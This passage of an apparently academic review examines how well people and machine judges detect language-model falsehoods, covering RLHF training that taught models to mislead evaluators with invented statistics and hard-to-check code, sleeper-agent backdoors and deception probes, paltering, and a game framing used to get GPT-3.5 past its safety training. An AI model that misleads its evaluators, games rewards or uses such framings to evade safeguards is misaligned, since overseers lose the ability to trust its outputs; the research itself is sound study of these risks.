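change in mistaken verdicts = ΔW − ΔR

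The models' accuracy barely changed, so these equations hold approximately. In programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4, so approvals of wrong programs rose by about 14 points (ΔW) and approvals of correct ones stayed about the same (ΔR ≈ 0). In the reading task with QuALITY ratings, approvals rose by 6.0 points and mistaken verdicts by 15.6, so evaluators accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

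Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending another. After training, it argued consistently and supported its claims with invented statistics or selected fragments of the story. The programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden tests.

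As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models improved at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often. In the reading task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### Doubts about the training

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training would have the same effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims.

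The paper by Wen and colleagues shows part of the difficulty. It lists the question and the answer options as training inputs for the reading task, but not the story. A reward model without the story can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can only reward arguments that sound right. Human raters are often in a similar position when they judge a chatbot, but they can usually check some of what it says.

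These objections weaken the claim that standard training produces such wrong answers, but human evaluators still accepted many of the ones they read. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. For now, that argument has stronger theoretical than empirical support.

### A probe that failed on unintended errors

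Wen and colleagues also tested whether a method for detecting deliberate deception would catch the new errors. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues had built a probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's training data was unrelated to code and consisted of the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other to get a direction inside the model, then measured how far the model's activations pointed that way while it wrote a program. This separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

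Wen and colleagues replaced the simple subtraction with a small neural network and searched for the best settings. Their probe still detected the sleeper agent's behaviour, but it did little better than guessing on the programs written by the model trained for approval.

One explanation is that the second model didn't register its programs as wrong, so there was nothing for such a probe to detect. But the sleeper agent also differs in that its bad behaviour can be switched on, and a probe might detect that it is on without representing whether the code is correct. (Some of the probes tested by von Klinski and colleagues had similarly learned to detect obedience instead of falsehood.) The result is good evidence that a probe's success on a deliberately built deceiver need not carry over to natural errors, but only weak evidence that the second model lacked latent knowledge of its errors. Testing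 for that knowledge would require a probe trained on correct and incorrect programs by the same model.

### Falsehoods that survive because people believe them

Training on approval seems to produce errors that fall between lies and confabulations. Suppose a model invents a statistic because invented statistics earned higher ratings in training than admissions of ignorance. If nothing in the model represents the figure as false, the statement is a confabulation. But it resembles a lie because training reinforced the habit for its effect on readers. Similarly, a moth's bark-like colouring is fitted to what birds can see, even though the moth doesn't know that birds hunt it.

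*Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggests that training on human feedback affects more than false statements. It compares a model before and after this training. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model also produced more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to create a false impression. A judge who checks each sentence separately would miss paltering because each statement is true.

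Errors shaped by training pressure should not get a third label between lie and confabulation. Those labels depend on what the speaker knew, while training pressure explains why the falsehood took the form it did. The same pressure can also produce a lie, if a model has the right answer but has learned to give one that pleases people more. An experimenter should record whether the model had the right answer and what its training rewarded, since either might affect the cues that a judge sees.

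In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made the model's wrong answers more like those of a human debater arguing for the wrong side, who quotes selectively and argues consistently. A judge who had practised against such debaters might therefore do better on these answers than on clumsier confabulations, even though the model did not intend to conceal anything. Invented quotations are an important exception, because judges in the debate experiments could rely on software to check quotations.

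The reading model is also not a pure example of unprompted error. Before the approval training, Wen and colleagues trained it to imitate answers and arguments from the New York debate experiment. If some of those arguments came from debaters assigned to defend the wrong answer, the model learned part of its style from deliberate lies.

### How well people judge ordinary answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used models that were neither told to lie nor specially trained. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions, and each model then explained its answers. Each of 301 people read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers had chosen questions on which the models'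 confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

For comparison, Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | The model's own probability | People reading its ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
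| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.59. If their ratings followed normal distributions with equal spread, this would correspond to a d′ of about 0.3. In the experiments with people and models told to argue for a wrong answer, d′ was between 1.3 and 1.8.

This difference doesn't establish that natural errors are harder to catch than assigned lies. The New York judges could question the speaker, and the quiz takers studied by Liu and colleagues could draw on what they already knew. The participants here had only a single explanation, and few of them had any expertise in the subjects. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. None of these experiments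 gave the same judges both natural errors and assigned lies on the same questions, which a fair test would require.

### Confident wording and long explanations

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also varied the length. Some explanations were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were short, and some stated only the answer and the level of certainty.

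People trusted explanations much less when the wording was unsure. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Reading a long explanation may make judges feel they have checked the answer, when they have only read more of the model's argument for it.

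Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own probability. They kept only the judgements in which an unsure explanation went with a low probability, a sure one with a high probability, and so on. In this subset, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the ordinary explanations. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell people which answer is right.

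So people can use expressed uncertainty as a cue if it matches the model's real uncertainty. These three models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of that uncertainty. This is partial evidence that confabulations don't sound much less sure than true answers, but all three models are now old, and later ones may express doubt differently.

The models' probabilities also make it harder to separate knowing from not knowing. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 46% and then defends it as though it were certain. If the model doesn't have the right answer, its statement isn't a lie about the facts. But the low probability is some evidence that the answer is doubtful, and the wording hides this from the reader. A label that records only whether the model had the right answer doesn't distinguish this error from a sincere-sounding mistake with a probability of 95%.

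### Fabrications on request, and the effect of warnings

Another way to study errors is to have a model make them up. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication and one with an obvious one. One question was about the colour of the sun seen from space. In the correct answer, the sun looked white. In the subtle fabrication, it had "a pale violet hue", and in the obvious one, it was neon green, a fact that space agencies kept closely guarded.

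Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 of these answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For about half of them, every answer appeared beside a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
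| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not of correct ones, so it seems to have slightly improved people's ability to tell the two apart instead of just making them suspicious. It did not stop them from liking or sharing the false answers.

Nahar and colleagues say that detection without the warning was at or below chance, but it isn't obvious what chance means on a five-point scale. The average ratings show that people did distinguish the three kinds of answer but were often reluctant to call a subtle fabrication inaccurate.

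The paper calls these answers hallucinations, but Nahar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for them, using a prompt that presented the task as a game to get around the model's safety training. The model had just answered the same questions correctly, so by the test of latent knowledge these are known falsehoods, and the game framing makes them close to fiction. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues more generally that errors written on instruction inevitably differ from those in real conversations, and it introduces a test set built entirely from real conversations. Nahar and colleagues' neon green sun answer shows one way they might differ. Its talk of secrets and revelations resembles a conspiracy theory, so a judge could reject it for that reason without knowing anything about the sun.

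Warnings have done less well in other studies. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those studies, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. Cabrera and colleagues told people where a system tended to fail, which helped them find its errors in three tasks.

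### Noticing, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it against another source, and acting on it, which experiments often merge. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on the answer, and few measured suspicion directly. A user may follow a wrong answer without ever doubting it, and training in lie detection could help that user. It would do little for someone who doubted the answer but had no time to check it.

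According to the review, people rely less on incorrect answers that come with sources, apparently because sources make the answers easier to check. Explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluent language and citation practices can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Both findings can be true because a citation helps a reader who follows it, while a reader who only notices it may take it as a sign of care, as the lawyer with the invented court cases evidently did.

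A model that performs well alone may not help its users much. In a study by Bean and colleagues, also in the review, members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who relied on their usual sources. Some of these failures must have come from the conversation, for instance if a user left out a symptom or ignored good advice, so researchers can't treat every wrong decision as a failure to detect a model's error.

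People may also remain unaware of the errors they accept. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers replaced an ordinary assistant with one that gave deliberately wrong answers, without telling participants. Accuracy fell to around 20% among participants who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but their confidence hardly changed. Those errors were planted, but the result gives no reason to think users would notice accidental ones more easily. Feedback helps, at least with models told to argue for an assigned answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learned to distrust a consistently wrong model only if they were shown the correct answers afterwards.

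Users can describe only the errors they notice. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations. More than half of these named poor content as the main sign, and some said that answers had contradicted common sense or one another. Another 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had encountered any, including one who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." It is therefore unclear whether poor content is the usual sign of hallucinations or only of those that are easy to notice.

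## Training people to detect lies

Untrained people are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covers 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average, they classified 54% of statements correctly. They identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a false-alarm rate of 39% and a d′ of about 0.2. The New York judges reached a d′ of about 1.4 with human consultants, but they could question the speaker and read verified quotations.

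Meeting many liars at work doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. In another meta-analysis, by Aamodt and Custer, professional lie-catchers averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for lay people. One reason may be that detectives seldom learn for certain which suspects lied.

### Gains on lies and gains on truths

Training helps a little. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. If accuracy is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a randomly chosen trained judge would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one 59% of the time. Effects in single experiments ranged from clear harm (−0.67) to a large benefit (1.42), and gains were bigger in published experiments (0.37)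 than in unpublished ones (0.20).

Eleven of the experiments reported lies and truths separately. Training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, but its effect on truths was only 0.06, which could easily be chance. This suggests that trained judges became better, on average, at telling lies from truths, because suspicion alone would have lowered their accuracy on truths. The average untrained judge, for example, identifies 47% of lies and mistakes 39% of truths for lies. If she became more suspicious but no more skilled, then by the time she identified 57% of lies, she would mistake 49% of truths for lies, and her overall accuracy would still be 54%.

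The average combines opposite results, though. Training made judges significantly less accurate on truths in three of the 11 experiments and significantly more accurate in six. The effect depended largely on what the course taught. Courses in signs of lying improved accuracy on lies (0.55) but barely changed accuracy on truths (−0.05). Courses in signs of truthfulness improved accuracy on truths (0.78) much more than accuracy on lies (0.25).

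Part of this pattern is probably a change in bias. Hauch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Masip and colleagues taught people cues unrelated to lying. Those who learned supposed signs of deception judged more statements to be lies, and those who learned supposed signs of truthfulness judged more to be true.

### Training in words and in demeanour

The content of the course also affected overall accuracy.

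| What the training covered | Experiments | Gain in overall accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on which statements were lies | 4 | 0.19 |
| Demeanour, meaning visible behaviour and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| A mixture | 9 | 0.34 |
| Verbal content | 7 | 0.65 |

Courses in verbal content teach judges to look for features of a remembered event, such as logical structure, plenty of detail and reported conversation. It makes sense that these courses work better than others, because what people say is a better guide to whether they are lying than how they behave. But most of these courses taught signs of truthfulness and none of the others did, so the advantage could come from studying words, from looking for signs of truth, or from both.

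The small gain from feedback came mainly from one unusually successful experiment, and the estimate fell to 0.06 when that experiment was excluded. Hauch and colleagues suggest that judges learn from feedback that they were wrong, but not which cue misled them.

Training people to read demeanour can fail even with human liars. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues studied a course in recognising micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal hidden emotion. They randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a bogus course or no training, and each person then judged five videos. Those who had studied micro-expressions did no better than the others. Training in demeanour cannot help people judge a chatbot that answers in text, because it has no face or voice. Most of the evidence on training concerns speakers whom judges could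 see and hear. Judges watched recordings in 82% of the pooled experiments and read transcripts in only 14%.

Courses of 5 to 20 minutes had no measurable effect (−0.03), while those of 21 to 60 minutes produced a gain of 0.39 and longer ones 0.49. Courses with written instructions worked, but lectures or videos alone did not. Practising on examples made no difference (0.34 with practice and 0.35 without). These comparisons are only rough guides because the experiments also differed in other ways. Still, they give little reason to expect a judge to improve just by facing one human debater after another.

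### Guidelines for spotting fake reviews

Judging fake reviews is closer to judging a chatbot, because readers have only the text. In *Don't be deceived*, Banerjee, Chua and Kim (2017) developed and tested a guideline for spotting fake hotel reviews. They collected 900 real reviews from three booking sites that accept reviews only from genuine travellers, and had 284 people write 900 fake ones about hotels where they had never stayed. They measured 83 features of the language and turned those that best separated real reviews from fake ones into advice for readers. They then asked 240 people to judge reviews, half with the guideline and half without it. Those with the guideline were better at identifying the fakes.

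Kronrod, Lee and Gordeliy (2017), in *Detecting Fictitious Consumer Reviews*, tested whether telling readers how fake reviews differ from real ones would help them spot the fakes. They reasoned that people who invent an experience draw on general knowledge instead of a particular memory, and so should use fewer past-tense verbs, fewer unusual words and more abstract language. Software found all three differences, but readers were right only 49% to 52% of the time. Telling some of them about the differences made them label more reviews as fake but didn't improve their detection rate. Readers have to judge from a single review, without the word counts across hundreds of reviews that a program can use.

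The teams also collected their reviews differently, which may explain why only one guideline worked. Kronrod and colleagues had volunteers write both the real and the fake reviews. Banerjee and colleagues used real reviews that guests had chosen to post and fake ones that people had written on request. Their guideline may therefore have taught readers to recognise writing done on request, a provenance cue that doesn't help them find a model's errors.

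Two of the hotel reviews show that the sensible rule of trusting the more detailed account can mislead readers. In the genuine review, a guest writes that the hotel is newly renovated, the staff are friendly and there is a buffet restaurant nearby. In the fake one, someone who never stayed at the hotel describes a free upgrade from a standard king room to a deluxe club room with a balcony and a view.

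### Feedback and advice in a game show

In the final round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each choose whether to split or steal a prize that averages over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk for about 20 seconds before choosing. Nearly all say they will split, but 46% steal.

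Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people 20 of these conversations and asked how likely a contestant was to steal. In their first experiment, 615 people were right 53.5% of the time. The 159 participants who learned the contestant's real choice after each guess did no better than those who didn't. Another group watched the clips without sound and did no better than chance.

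A machine-learning model did better, correctly predicting the choices of 65.6% of contestants outside its training data. For a second experiment with 597 people, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used the model's more confident predictions to flag the contestants in four of 20 clips, two as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, though participants didn't know how reliable they were. One group saw each flag before the clip, another saw it afterwards, and a control group saw no flags. The table gives the share of correct guesses. For the control group, the top two rows refer to the clips that were flagged for the other groups.

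| Clips | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely to steal, according to the model | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Likely to steal, according to the model | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| No flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |
| All clips | 54.4% | 59.2% | 55.4% |

Flags shown before a clip helped people tell lies from truth and did not just make them suspicious. On the flagged clips, the AUROC of people's guesses rose from 0.54 to 0.66. Flags shown afterwards helped less, since people who had already formed an impression tended to keep it. The AUROC rose only to 0.58, which could be chance.

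People showed little sign of learning from the flags. Those who saw them first were also about 3 points more accurate on clips without flags, but they had this advantage before they saw any flags, and it didn't grow as they saw more. They seem to have followed good advice, so without the flags they would probably have done no better than the control group.

Few of the model's cues would help people judge chatbots either. The model used facial expressions and voice, along with the contestant's age and the size of the prize. Age and prize size help predict who will steal, but they are not signs of lying. Also, a promise to split is a lie only if the contestant already intends to steal, and some may decide after the conversation.

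### Teaching people about model errors

Experiments on helping people spot model errors have mostly used warnings or general information instead of practice. Nahar and colleagues tested a warning that didn't explain how to find an error. They had worried that a warning might make people blindly sceptical, but it slightly improved participants' ability to tell fabrications from accurate content, at least when the fabrications were written on request.

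General lessons about AI may have side effects. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to groups, one of which watched videos explaining generative AI. They measured how well people could tell genuine from false news and, separately, how inclined they were to think news false. Learning about generative AI made people find news less believable. The experiment did not test chatbot answers, but it suggests that doubt about one kind of text can spread to another.

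Direct experience with a model can make people's distrust more selective, as it did in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, but the model in that experiment was arguing for assigned answers. None of these experiments gave people practice on a model's natural errors and then tested them on new ones, so they can't show whether such practice would help people tell errors from correct answers or only make them more suspicious.

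### What practice against human liars might carry over

No published experiment appears to have trained people on human lies and then tested them on model falsehoods. The nearest evidence comes from the New York judges, many of whom had judged human debates before they judged GPT-4. In consultancy, they rejected GPT-4's wrong answers more often than human consultants' wrong answers, but they also rejected its right answers more often. There was no comparison group of judges without that practice, so the effect of the practice is unknown. The wrong answers GPT-4 defended were also assigned to it rather than being its own mistakes.

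Training people to detect lies might teach them to read signs of a speaker's state of mind, to check claims against evidence, or to expect more falsehoods. Each should have a different effect on how they judge a model's confabulations, but nobody has tested these predictions directly.

Since a confabulating model has nothing to conceal, signs of a speaker's state of mind should be useless or misleading for detecting its errors. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A judge who looks for evasiveness or incompetence would accept a fluent confabulation as readily as a true answer, so her hit rate would equal her false-alarm rate and her d′ would be 0. Training in verbal content could push d′ below 0 by teaching her to trust detailed, well-organised accounts, if a model's false answers are more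 detailed and better organised than its true ones.

A habit of checking should carry over better, because a false claim conflicts with the evidence whatever the speaker knew. Let v be the share of statements that the judge could check, k the chance that she checks one of these, and g the chance that she rejects a statement she hasn't checked. If checking always gives the right verdict, then

H = vk + (1 − vk)g

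F = (1 − vk)g

Suppose a trainee checks half of the statements she can check and rejects a fifth of all the statements she doesn't check. If only 20% of statements are checkable, as when people keep their stories vague, she rejects 28% of false statements and 18% of true ones. If a chatbot supplies names and dates that make 80% of its statements checkable, she rejects 52% of false statements and 12% of true ones. If she has nothing to check the answers against, the habit of checking doesn't help her, and she rejects 20% of both.

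People can probably learn to recognize unreliable information. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study in which a one-hour lesson made people better at telling reliable from unreliable health information. However, judging debates in which software guarantees that quotations are genuine might teach people to trust anything in quotation marks, including a citation that a chatbot has invented.

An expectation of more falsehoods should carry over fully, whether or not it is appropriate. By Bayes' rule,

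odds that an answer is false = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence

Suppose an answer has a feature that is three times as common in false answers as in true ones. If half of all answers are false, the feature raises the odds that this one is false from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. If only one answer in ten is false, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. In the second case, a judge who still expects half of all answers to be false would reject an answer that is probably true.

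Most lie-detection experiments encourage this expectation by presenting equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to examine what that equal split implies. Knowing the split may also make training look more effective. Hauch and colleagues found a gain of 0.45 when judges were told the proportion of lies in advance, compared with 0.22 when they were not.

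Greater suspicion would raise a judge's hit rate on confabulations and her false-alarm rate on true answers without changing d′, the measure of how well she tells the two apart. If a study reported only how many confabulations she caught, the increase would look like skill transferred from detecting lies.

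## Training machine judges on deliberate falsehoods and testing them on other errors

Researchers can train a machine judge on thousands of deliberate falsehoods, then test it on errors that nobody planned. This comes close to the experiment that nobody has run with human judges. The most encouraging result concerns computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in programs written by ChatGPT. People had planted most of the faults it learned from.

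### Planting bugs in a model's code

Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, and wrote an explanation of each bug as if pointing it out in a code review. They also had an existing critic model review the altered program, and were asked to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, although McAleese and colleagues did not enforce it strictly.

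The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own explanations. A good critique mentioned the planted bug, missed no other serious problem and did not invent any. OpenAI then used the overall ratings to train the critic through RLHF. When the finished critic reviews a program, a search procedure generates 28 critiques made up of comments on quoted lines, then picks the one with the highest value of

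reward score + λ × number of quoted passages

The reward score is the rating the reward model predicts. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist.

These planted bugs are closest to the category of deliberate human lies. But the contractor did not have to persuade anyone that the program worked, so a judge could learn little from them about how a person sounds when lying.

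The critic could still have learned to recognise human editing, a provenance cue. To check whether the edits were easy to detect, McAleese and colleagues trained separate classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. The task was hard for small models. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The critics must therefore have used something other than what the classifier had learned about altered code.

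### From planted bugs to natural ones

For natural errors, McAleese and colleagues used untampered programs written by ChatGPT in which a human rater had already found a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these programs to critiques by other contractors in 62.8% of comparisons, and to critiques by ordinary ChatGPT in 62.7%. The contractors who wrote critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

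Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. The drop doesn't measure how much worse the critic did on natural bugs, because the human critiques it was compared with also changed. The natural set includes only bugs that a person had already noticed, so people should do better on it. McAleese and colleagues confirm that the natural bugs were easier for people to find, and also less severe.

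An appendix to the paper compares planted and natural bugs more directly. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that contractors rarely planted. On natural bugs, this version could even give a less complete list of serious problems than ChatGPT. The search procedure made the critiques more complete on both kinds, so part of the success on natural bugs came from the extra search at test time. McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ considerably from the errors models make naturally, and suggest training models to plant the bugs.

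McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on unaltered programs. According to an automated evaluation by GPT-4, these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs than critics whose training included inserted bugs. This is probably because contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when nobody had told them what was wrong with the program, and the reward model learned from their inconsistent ratings. Inserted errors may therefore be better training material even if they are unlike natural ones, because somebody knows exactly where they are.

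The natural test set still contains only errors that people had noticed. In one of two experiments that went beyond these, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating this much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques may have persuaded some reviewers too easily, but the result suggests that CriticGPT finds some errors that people miss.

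The other experiment used hidden tests to establish which programs were wrong. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. Good results on errors that raters had noticed did not guarantee good results on errors identified by hidden tests.

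CriticGPT does not need to judge whether anyone was honest. In one example, a model was asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's full path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. This criticism is valid whether a contractor or a model wrote the line. In the same review, CriticGPT overstated how serious some other issues were. Model critics also produced confabulations of their own, reporting more trivial and imaginary bugs than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote fewer confabulations than CriticGPT did alone.

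A model produced the natural bugs, so they belong in the bottom row of the four-cell table, but their column is unclear. OpenAI built CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same starting model, so if CriticGPT can recognise a bug, ChatGPT may also have had the information needed to avoid it. Some of these bugs are probably confabulations, and the rest are known falsehoods at most in the weak sense that the model contained the relevant knowledge.

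### Classifiers that learn who wrote the text

A text classifier only outputs a label and can score well by relying on style, whereas a critic that explains what is wrong with a particular line has to deal with its content. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten classifiers on real and fake celebrity news written by people and fake celebrity news written by ChatGPT. For the ChatGPT fakes, they gave the model the title and description of a human-written fake and told it to fabricate an article.

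One of the classifiers, built on the language model RoBERTa, detected 99.9% of the fake articles written by ChatGPT but only 78% of those written by people. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles, the classifier labelled 76% of these true articles fake, compared with 19% of real articles written by people. Its training data had included no true text written by a model, so the style of machine-written text had always appeared with false content. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data cut the share of ChatGPT's true articles labelled fake to 9% and raised the share of human-written fakes detected to 84%.

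Training only on human text removes this shortcut, because authorship no longer predicts the label. In *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023) trained classifiers on real and fake celebrity news written by people and tested them on ChatGPT's articles. The classifiers distinguished ChatGPT's fakes from its paraphrases of real news almost as accurately as they distinguished human fakes from real human articles. Classifiers trained only on ChatGPT's articles transferred poorly to human ones, often labeling human fakes as real.

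The shortcut returned when training sets mixed human and ChatGPT writing. When all the real news in training came from ChatGPT and all the fakes came from people, a classifier caught only 4% of ChatGPT's fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat human writing as fake. When ChatGPT wrote a third of the fakes in training, the figure rose to 98%. The classifier did well on human fakes in both cases, so a test on those alone would not have revealed the problem.

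The successful transfer from human to model text is less relevant to confabulation than it seems. These classifiers were trained on human falsehoods and tested on falsehoods that ChatGPT wrote on instruction, which are knowing lies if they are lies at all. (The human fakes may not all be lies either, since a gossip writer may believe a false rumour.) Every ChatGPT fake also retold a fake story that a person had written, so a classifier that had learned the typical topics of false celebrity stories could recognise them in ChatGPT's versions. That knowledge would not help it detect an accidental error in an otherwise accurate article.

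Changing the subject of the articles reduced accuracy more than changing the author did. Su and colleagues also tested their classifiers on political news, using 97 fake articles written by humans and 97 by ChatGPT. For the RoBERTa classifier trained on human text, accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on real human articles, 16 on human fakes, 7 on ChatGPT's fakes and 6 on its paraphrases. Across the five types of classifier, the drop on real human articles ranged from 5 to 52 points.

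### Language models as judges of human liars

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge without special training. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) describe 12 experiments in which Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. They varied the topic and length of the recordings, the share of lies, and the persona the model had to adopt. In one experiment, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to a Michigan State University news release, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

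The model was no better than untrained people at telling lies from truths. Given its false-alarm rate of 80.5%, its d′ was about 0.2, the same as theirs. But it was biased toward judging statements to be lies, whereas people tend to judge them true. Reporting only its results on lies would therefore make it look far better than people, who identify about 47% of lies on average.

The bias also changed with the material. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and reached its best accuracy, 57.7%. In interviews about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. This leads to many errors when most interviewees are honest. With a realistic share of lies, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time.

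Newer models have done better on written lies. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) had eight models judge 200 reviews from an enlarged version of the Chicago hotel collection, half of them fake. They either asked a neutral question, added a reminder that the review might be deceptive, or told the models that half of the reviews were deceptive. The table shows the results for the best model that reasons step by step before answering (o3) and the best one that doesn't (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

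| Model and prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, neutral question | 59% | 25% | 0.9 |
| o3, reminder | 75% | 26% | 1.3 |
| o3, told that half are fake | 60% | 26% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, neutral question | 33% | 8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, reminder | 43% | 26% | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, told that half are fake | 50% | 39% | 0.3 |

With 100 reviews of each kind, each d′ is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so the differences in o3's d′ between prompts may be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results suggest that warnings can make detection worse. The more the prompt encouraged suspicion, the more lies the model caught, but its false alarms rose faster and it became worse at telling fake reviews from real ones. Most of the eight models had the opposite bias and judged too many reviews truthful. GPT-4.1 judged 93% of the reviews truthful even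 with the reminder.

Even o3's result may not reflect skill at detecting lies, because guests had posted the truthful reviews online, while other people wrote the fake ones on request. The reviews have also been public for years, so the models' training data may include them. Both studies test their judges only on human lies and truths, not on a model's errors.

### Ranking statements and setting a cut-off

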